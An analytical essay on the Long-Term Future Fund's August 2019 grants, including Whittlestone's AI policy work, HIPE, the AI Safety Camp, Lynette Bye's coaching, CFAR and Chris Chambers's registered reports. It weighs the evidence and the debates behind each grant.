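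The largest grant of the round paid for a year of Whittlestone's work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. She would spend about 30% of her time on machine learning courses and the rest on how today's AI policy might affect the long-term future. She wrote in her application that most research on AI's long-term effects was about problems that would arise from future systems as capable as people, but that automated surveillance could lead to lasting authoritarian rule, and disinformation could leave a society less able to deal with other threats. Many governments were writing AI strategies at the time, and she wanted to start with the British government's because she already had contacts there.

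Habryka thought his colleagues backed her mainly because they had seen her work for years, including dozens of early articles for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. For his own assessment, he read two of her policy papers and her blog.

Habryka liked the first paper's argument that published principles of AI ethics are too vague to guide anyone because they don't explain how to trade one value against another. The paper gave four examples of such conflicts: better services against privacy, accurate predictions against equal treatment, personalisation against solidarity, and convenient automation against human dignity. He found this "a breath of fresh air" in a debate he thought was mostly about public relations. But he did not see how a paper could change companies' incentives to make popular gestures, or how he could tell in advance whether someone would succeed at changing them. He hoped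 the applicant would focus on conceptual work, which he felt able to judge.

The second paper compared safety practices in biology, computer security and research ethics boards, and considered what they implied for releasing machine learning research. He called it shallow but a fine first step. Both papers drew on bioethics, which he considered a broken field whose ethics boards had become adversaries of doctors. He feared a similar split between AI ethicists and machine learning researchers. He was most enthusiastic about her blog, where he saw independent thinking and a real effort to explain.

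#### Habryka's criticism of the bridging article

Because CFI would receive the money and employ Whittlestone, Habryka also examined the institution. He chose an article by Stephen Cave, CFI's director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also in Cambridge. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argued that people worried about current harms and people worried about superhuman AI had more in common than they thought.

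Habryka took the article's three main points to be that design choices made now may persist in much more capable systems, that governments can prepare for foreseeable changes such as job losses, and that today's norms and institutions will have long-term effects. He read it as an attempt to reconcile two camps, and objected to the terms it proposed.

Habryka first objected to the definition of "long-term" in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which put mass unemployment beside the loss of control over superhuman AI. The article cited the physicist Max Tegmark for the long-term view, but Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* classes unemployment as a short-term concern. Habryka added that all the article's concrete examples came from the less extreme end. This criticism seems fair, although the abstract in Cambridge's repository gives only superhuman AI as an example of a long-term concern.

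He also doubted the article's two policy examples. The first was that a legal requirement for explainable AI would steer money towards transparent systems. Habryka replied that there may be no explanation for a machine learning system's loan decision beyond a mass of correlations, and that until someone could define explainability, a law requiring it would be either empty or harmful. The second was a rule that only humans may decide to kill. Habryka quoted Nick Bostrom, who doubted that much would change if a bored 19-year-old had to press a button whenever an instruction to fire appeared on a screen. In 2019 Habryka's starting assumption was that governments could not yet establish any good AI regulation, because people understood the technology so poorly at the time.

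His remaining objections were about strategy. He borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of policy debates to a tug-of-war, in which an outsider achieves more by pulling the rope sideways than by joining a team. He thought that tying existential risk to a polarised subject like unemployment would make later cooperation harder. He also thought the two camps reasoned differently, as physicists and architects do even when they study the same building.

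Whittlestone's project depended most on the claim that today's institutions will last. Habryka countered by quoting Yudkowsky's warning that a grant-seeker can connect almost any issue to the fate of humanity through a long enough chain of possibilities. That is a good reason to ask how strong each link is. But Whittlestone had proposed to study such links, so the warning seems to be more a reason to do her research carefully than a reason not to do it.

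Habryka then extended his criticism to most of CFI's and CSER's work, but admitted that what he had written did not justify this. It didn't, since the article was only two pages long and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, then a new journal, had invited it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He still supported the grant because he thought that CFI would let Whittlestone choose her own topics and that other funders would probably restrict her more.

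#### Her reply and the later debate

Whittlestone replied in the comments that there were probably some fundamental differences of approach, but that much of the disagreement might come from poor communication. She accepted that both centres could explain their goals better to effective altruists, and said she might write separately about whether bridging the camps was useful. Habryka and Pace welcomed a discussion. Pace thought the main disagreement was over how much AI policy needs new concepts and how to work out which ones.

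She returned to the subject in a later paper, written with a colleague, about the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They observed that "near-term" issues, such as privacy, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, are usually concrete, fairly well understood and closely tied to recent progress in machine learning. The label therefore describes more than timing. This partly addresses Habryka's complaint about definitions, including his uncertainty over whether the bridging article treated drone swarms as a near-term or a long-term issue.

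*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) had already proposed that the two sides end their dispute by uniting around their shared interest in AI. *Bridging the gap* later borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. This avoids one of Habryka's objections, because nobody has to pretend that the two camps think alike, but it doesn't remove his worry about polarisation, since a shared policy can still make enemies for both sides.

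### Why so few grantees wrote online

A commenter on the August announcement asked why most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in April and August had little or no visible online presence. Manheim was one of two exceptions the commenter could think of. The commenter would have been most excited to fund people who posted good ideas on LessWrong, and named five, including Evan Hubinger, the first author of the mesa-optimisation paper. The commenter wondered whether such people were not applying, or whether the managers preferred people they had met or who had better credentials.

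Habryka thought the main reason was that few active online writers applied. He was usually excited when one did, though he might disagree with the commenter about which posts showed competence. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, agreed that the best LessWrong contributors were not applying. He added that most alignment researchers rarely posted there, and that those who attended private research retreats or visited places like MIRI and FHI were better on average than those who posted. The original commenter had guessed that only 10 to 20 people were seriously interested in alignment work but were neither paid for it nor posting online. After reading Kulveit's answer, the commenter thought there might be many more and asked him for a number. The commenter also saw no easy way to get into the field's more private discussions.

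One of the five named writers also answered. He had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had turned him down. He was about to try again but had no references, because he knew few people in the field. He suspected that isolated researchers are more likely to post online, since they have no colleagues to give them feedback, and that they also have nobody to vouch for them. If he was right, a fund that relied heavily on references would tend to miss some of the people whose work was easiest to inspect.

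In the next round the fund gave $30,000 to John Wentworth, another of the five. Its November report says one of the main reasons was his frequent posting on the AI Alignment Forum and the favourable responses from leading researchers there. This fits Habryka's explanation that good online writers could get money if they applied. But Wentworth had also recently attended MIRI's summer programme and had strong references from several alignment researchers, so his grant does not show how the fund would have treated an equally good writer whom nobody knew.

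## Grants based on a programme's results or an outside report

The remaining four grants totalled $160,635, or 39% of the round. HIPE, the AI Safety Camp and Lynette Bye already had programmes running, so the managers could ask what these had achieved. For Chris Chambers, Habryka relied on a long report by Let's Fund, a group that researches promising projects and raises money for them. He also wrote up the withdrawn recommendation for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which received the $150,000 from a private donor instead. There he gives his fullest account of how much a funder should want to measure.

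### HIPE and the Cabinet Office desk

Volunteers had run HIPE until then. They studied how civil servants could do more good in the British government, shared their findings through workshops and blog posts, and advised people individually. The $60,000 grant covered part of the cost of a full-time employee for two years, plus some office and travel expenses.

The Cabinet Office, a central British government department, had agreed to give this employee a desk and pay some of the overheads. Toner took this as a sign that HIPE was reaching its intended audience. That seems fair, since officials would be unlikely to house a group they thought useless. But a desk costs a department very little, and it is weak evidence that any civil servant changed jobs or made better decisions because of HIPE. Toner acknowledged that HIPE had no robust way of tracking its impact, and she wanted a fuller evaluation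 before any renewal.

The fund gave Hilton another grant in November, for a different project. Habryka recommended $62,000 for the staff of a parliamentary group on the rights of future generations, and wrote that many members of Parliament had found its contributions valuable. His explanation doesn't mention HIPE, so it doesn't provide the evaluation Toner had asked for.

### The AI Safety Camp

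The camp brought together 25 to 30 people who hoped to become AI safety researchers. They would spend a few days choosing projects and forming teams, work together online for several weeks, and then meet for a retreat of about a week. The organisers credited earlier camps with two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts.

Habryka was least certain about this grant of all those he recommended in August. He had little evidence about the previous two camps, and by default he expected little from research by beginners. His main worry was mentoring. All the participants in the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but he found no sign that an alignment researcher had commented on any of it. Newcomers need feedback on whether their research direction makes sense, and few experts will work through a stranger's repository to give it.

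After signing off on the grant, he learned that some of the feedback he had received was about the Human Aligned AI Summer School, an event with some of the same organisers. He had said in April that he wanted to talk to the organisers before renewing their funding, but the next application came sooner than he expected and he didn't find time for the full conversation. He was reassured that experienced researchers would attend the new project-selection workshop, but wrote that he would not fund another camp without spending significantly more time investigating it.

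Three months later the fund paid $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. Habryka said he had changed his mind because he had contacted more past participants, whose replies were quite positive overall, and because he had come to think that this kind of event mattered more than he had assumed. The replies at least corrected the mistake about the summer school. But he did not report any new assessment of the research, and participants can enjoy a camp and learn from it without producing good research.

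#### Later assessments

The most detailed later evidence is an assessment by Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, which the camp's organisers commissioned for $10,000. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton investigated independently, though the directors and organisers could comment on a draft.

Holton looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps. Apart from their camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after attending. Eight of those 21, or 7.9% of the full group, had no previous research experience in AI or a related field. He therefore estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. For about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, his middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000.

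The full range was wider, at $6,000 to $60,000, and even that depends on the 5 to 10%. Holton also surveyed past participants, and four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If they were the only ones among all 249 attendees, the rate falls to 1.6% and the cost rises to between about $37,000 and $187,000. That is probably too pessimistic, since some who didn't reply must have benefited. But the 7.9% may be too high, because people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in the field, and some of the eight might have entered it anyway. A comparison with similar people who did not attend would have helped.

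Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work. In the comments, someone from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, argued that the field is limited mostly by mentoring rather than money. If so, adding beginners is worth less than the cost figures suggest. Habryka had a similar worry in 2019.

The assessment is also an imperfect guide to the August grant. Holton tracked participants from three online camps, whereas the August grant was for an event that included a retreat and that the organisers had renamed the AI Safety Research Program. One reader objected to treating all the camps as one programme because their formats, leaders and participants had differed so much. Habryka later said he felt pretty good about the fund's early grants but expected much less from camps after 2021, because the people leading the projects seemed to him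 markedly weaker.

The AI Safety Camp has survived at least one funding crisis. In early 2024, when 130 participants were working on 26 projects, its organisers warned that they were running out of money to live on and that the programme would probably end. They held a tenth edition in 2025 and planned an eleventh, a three-month online programme, for January to April 2026 (AI Safety Camp, 2025). In early 2026 they were seeking at least $126,000 for a twelfth and hoped to develop more projects aimed at slowing down AI development.

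The AI Safety Camp's organisers say in a fundraising appeal that alumni have founded ten organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety. In another appeal, they say that projects begun at the camp have received $1.4 million in grants. Some of that money came from the LTFF, including $125,000 for a single team, so the total partly reflects the fund's later opinion of the camp's projects. The figures don't separate what the camp caused from what its participants would have done anyway.

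### Lynette Bye's testimonials

Bye coached people in the effective altruism community on setting priorities and spending more time on focused work. She expected to hold over 600 sessions with about 100 clients in the following year. Half her clients at the time worked at organisations such as FHI, MIRI and DeepMind. The $23,000 grant would let her charge people like them perhaps $10 to $50 a call instead of $125.

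Habryka thought productivity coaching was hard to do full-time when young, because a young coach has little work experience to draw on. In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, he judged that Bye only just met his high bar. Her website had about 60 testimonials, none of which mentioned anything negative. Most gave little detail and were similar in structure.

Even if only one client in twenty was disappointed, which would be an excellent record, a random sample of 60 clients would include no disappointed ones only about 5% of the time. It is much more likely that the happy clients were the ones who wrote, or whose words reached the website. A mediocre coach with enough clients could fill a page in the same way, so the page does little to help a funder tell a good coach from a mediocre one. Habryka concluded that the page shouldn't change his mind much, and suspected that the wish to win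 a grant had affected the selection.

Habryka preferred another applicant's approach, which was to ask people to write to the fund anonymously. In November, he recommended a grant to a therapist partly because many clients had sent praise through a channel the therapist did not control. Clients who write in may still be unusually satisfied, but the applicant hasn't removed the complaints.

Bye got the grant mainly because she was so well organised. She tracked her results, and Habryka was confident that if her coaching had no effect, she would have noticed and moved on to something else. He also thought she reliably gave most clients a small improvement. Good coaches are hard to find, and trying several is slow and expensive, so a reliable one is worth having even if she rarely makes a big difference to anyone's work.

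Habryka's evidence for this reliability, however, included the testimonials he had discounted. He partly recognised the problem, since he thought the wording of her questions might have discouraged both complaints and reports of very large gains. The amount clients pay would be a better test. Habryka had encouraged her to charge them at least something, because people who spend $50 on a session presumably think they are getting something for it.

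### CFAR and the costs of legibility

CFAR ran workshops of about four days to teach techniques for reasoning and making decisions, and to find people who might work on AI safety. In its application, which the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement quotes, CFAR reported that 27% of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It also listed 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety. Sixteen were at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team and two at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, with one each at the research organisation Ought, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind's safety team.

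These numbers are impressive for a field that was still small, but CFAR sought out people who were already likely to enter it, so the conference figure would be high even if the workshops had changed nobody's career. The most important evidence was CFAR's estimates of how much difference it had made to each graduate, but CFAR gave these to the managers in a confidential section, so donors could not check them.

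Habryka was satisfied with CFAR's record in recruitment and training but could not make sense of its long-term plans. He attributed much of this difficulty to legibility, or how easily outsiders can understand, measure and check an organisation's work, an idea he took from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. A natural forest, for example, may be more productive than a grid of spruce but is harder for officials to regulate and tax.

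Habryka compared CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets and distributes them in poor countries. A donor can check how many nets it has handed out, and would be surprised to learn it had spent a tenth of its money on preachers. He then imagined a version of the charity whose staff could do whatever they thought best, from deworming to political campaigns. It might do more good, but donors would have to assess the staff's judgement instead of counting nets. He thought CFAR was more like this imagined charity.

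He thought legibility had drawbacks, because people learn to produce whatever the funder measures. Charities choose work that will look good to donors, job applicants learn to imitate the signs of a good candidate, and grant applicants leave out bad news, as he suspected had happened with Bye's testimonials. An organisation may also have to keep a promise to funders even after it finds something better to do. But he thought CFAR was not legible enough. Evidence that convinces people with different viewpoints also helps an organisation find out whether its work has any effect.

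In the end, he supported CFAR because he trusted it. He had learned a lot from Anna Salamon, who made many of its strategic decisions, and had made some of his best decisions at its events. He expected other people to find this unconvincing. He and Zhu had much the same kind of evidence for the applicants they knew personally, and a donor who didn't know Salamon had little other evidence to rely on.

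#### The case for a trial

Several commenters thought CFAR could do better than this. One asked why it charged for its advice instead of putting everything online for free, as 80,000 Hours did. The commenter put the price at about £3,000 and doubted that the techniques were new. CFAR's "murphyjitsu", for example, is a renamed pre-mortem, in which people imagine a plan has failed and ask why.

Habryka agreed about the pre-mortem but said that CFAR's job was to teach, and that most people can't learn calculus from a book alone either. CFAR reduced or waived the fee for promising people who could not afford it. The fees from everyone else had allowed CFAR to exist before there were many donors, and showed that the people paying them valued the product.

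Another commenter, who had learned the same concepts by reading, proposed that CFAR spend a few tens of thousands of dollars on writing good online material and running a randomised trial to compare people who read it with people who attended a workshop. Habryka offered to help with the trial. He expected the written material to do little by itself, because he had often failed to persuade friends to read about these ideas until a workshop made them interested. He said that even established effective altruists, including many staff at CEA, had first encountered the ideas at a workshop. The commenter partly changed their mind, but still thought that decisions involving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year needed firmer evidence.

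The proposed trial would have tested the teaching well, but it would have been less useful for measuring recruitment, which CFAR called probably its most important effect. The 24 careers CFAR listed come to about 2% of its 1,045 alumni. If workshops raised the chance of such a career from 1% to 2%, a trial would need more than 4,000 participants to be likely to detect the difference. Workshops aimed at programmers and mathematicians probably had higher rates, but CFAR would still have struggled to find enough participants.

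Max Daniel suggested easier ways to be transparent, such as describing what CFAR taught and why, publishing attendance figures, and keeping a list of lessons learned. Habryka replied that CFAR had already done much of this, but agreed that it should be easier for outsiders to understand. A list of past mistakes would have been difficult to game and would have given donors information that the placement figures could not.

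### Chris Chambers and registered reports

Chambers, a professor at Cardiff University, wanted journals to offer registered reports. The $36,635 grant freed him from teaching so that he could persuade editors to adopt the format and help them introduce it. Jacob Hilton submitted the application, using research by Hauke Hillebrandt, a co-founder of Let's Fund. Habryka wrote that he probably would not have been comfortable recommending the grant without that research. However, Let's Fund was itself backing Chambers, so the research was not disinterested.

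In a registered report, scientists send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes to the design. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results. The scientists then do the study, and reviewers check that the scientists followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions.

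The format addresses two problems. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments often stay unpublished and the literature looks more favourable than it should. Scientists can also measure many things and report only those that worked. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance of seeming to work on at least one.

Habryka expected this to improve clinical research and psychology, and to help society somewhat in handling new technology wisely. He called the grant a hedge that would be more valuable if global catastrophes were less likely and less imminent than he believed. It was the only application in the round for improving science in general.

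#### The hundred treatments

Habryka disagreed with Chambers mainly over the long-term goal of making registered reports compulsory for clinical trials. He asked readers to imagine a disease with 100 possible treatments. Nobody has a good theory of the disease, so each treatment is unlikely to work, but at least one probably will.

Under the existing system, researchers register and run the trials one by one. The failures appear in minor journals, where specialists can find them. When a treatment succeeds, a leading journal publishes the trial and many doctors hear about it. If registered reports were compulsory, the leading journal would have to decide whether to publish each trial before anyone knew the results. It would reject all 100 proposals because they would look equally unpromising. The successful trial would then appear in a minor journal, like the failures, and few people would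 notice it.

Habryka concluded from the example that journals both certify that studies are sound and choose which ones busy readers should see, and that a study's result is part of what makes it worth seeing. Accepting a few of the trials at random wouldn't solve the problem, and waiting to publish many experiments together would raise costs.

He also worried that papers would explain their results and the implications for theory less clearly, because the reviewers' final checklist did not cover either. Another round of approval might also add to the already heavy bureaucracy of clinical research, he thought, although early feedback could save some scientists from running a bad study. But he did not think the grant would cause any of these problems, because he expected registered reports to make up at most 10 to 30% of articles in a field's top journals.

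#### Hillebrandt's reply

Hillebrandt replied at length in the comments, defending compulsory registered reports for trials. Habryka already supported registering trials in advance, and Hillebrandt argued that registered reports just do this properly, since ordinary registrations are often vague and nobody reviews them. A researcher who faces 20 either-or choices in an analysis has 1,048,576 possible analyses, and a loose plan leaves most of them open. Scientists can still explore their data in a registered report, as long as they label it as exploration.

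He first questioned whether the trials of the 100 treatments were worth running. If a treatment has almost no chance of working, its trial is probably too expensive, and running many such trials produces false positives. He understated the second point. If exactly one of the 100 treatments works, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting it, and each useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work, then on average almost six treatments will appear to work. About five of those results will be false, so a leading journal that waited for positive results would mostly publicise mistakes.

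Hillebrandt also thought that limited space was a problem from the days of print. Scientists now find articles through searches, citations and colleagues on social media, and an online journal can publish as many sound negative results as it likes. A single team could put all 100 treatments in one paper, though that would work less well for separate teams working years apart. Readers' attention is still limited, and a doctor who isn't looking for a new treatment will not search for one. But a journal could remove much of Habryka's difficulty by promising publication in advance and deciding afterwards which results to put on its front page.

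Habryka had predicted that no major journal would publish only registered reports, because it would not want to miss a revolutionary result. Hillebrandt replied that this policy leads top journals to publish exaggerated findings. He compared publishing in them to an auction, where the winner tends to be a bidder who has overestimated the prize. He thought journals that ignored registered reports might lose influence if such reports proved more trustworthy.

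He expected clarity to improve, because reviewers would study the methods closely instead of being impressed by the results, and authors would still want to write well enough to be cited. He did not think bureaucracy was one of medicine's main problems. He also said that most scientists who had used the format found it pleasant, with more of the work at the start. Those scientists had chosen the format, so their experience is weak evidence about compulsory use.

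#### Adoption and results

About 140 journals offered registered reports when the fund made the grant. By 2022 the number had passed 300, and in 2023 *Nature* began accepting them in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. In 2021 Chambers also helped start Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies independently of journals. Journals generally make the format optional, so the compulsory system that Habryka and Hillebrandt argued about has not been tried. The format was spreading before August 2019, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from Chambers's extra time.

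A 2021 study provides better evidence on how registered reports affect the literature. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may be because many of the registered reports were replications. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe for honest tests of uncertain ideas, so much of the difference is probably due to less biased reporting in registered reports.

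Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, also in 2021, asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparable articles. On average, the researchers rated the registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, most clearly for the rigour of their methods and analysis, but the differences in novelty and creativity were too small to be sure of. Several of the team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, and scientists who choose it may already be more careful. Still, the ratings are evidence against Habryka's fear that the format would make papers worse overall. They do not test his example of the 100 treatments, which is about who hears of a result rather than the quality of the study.
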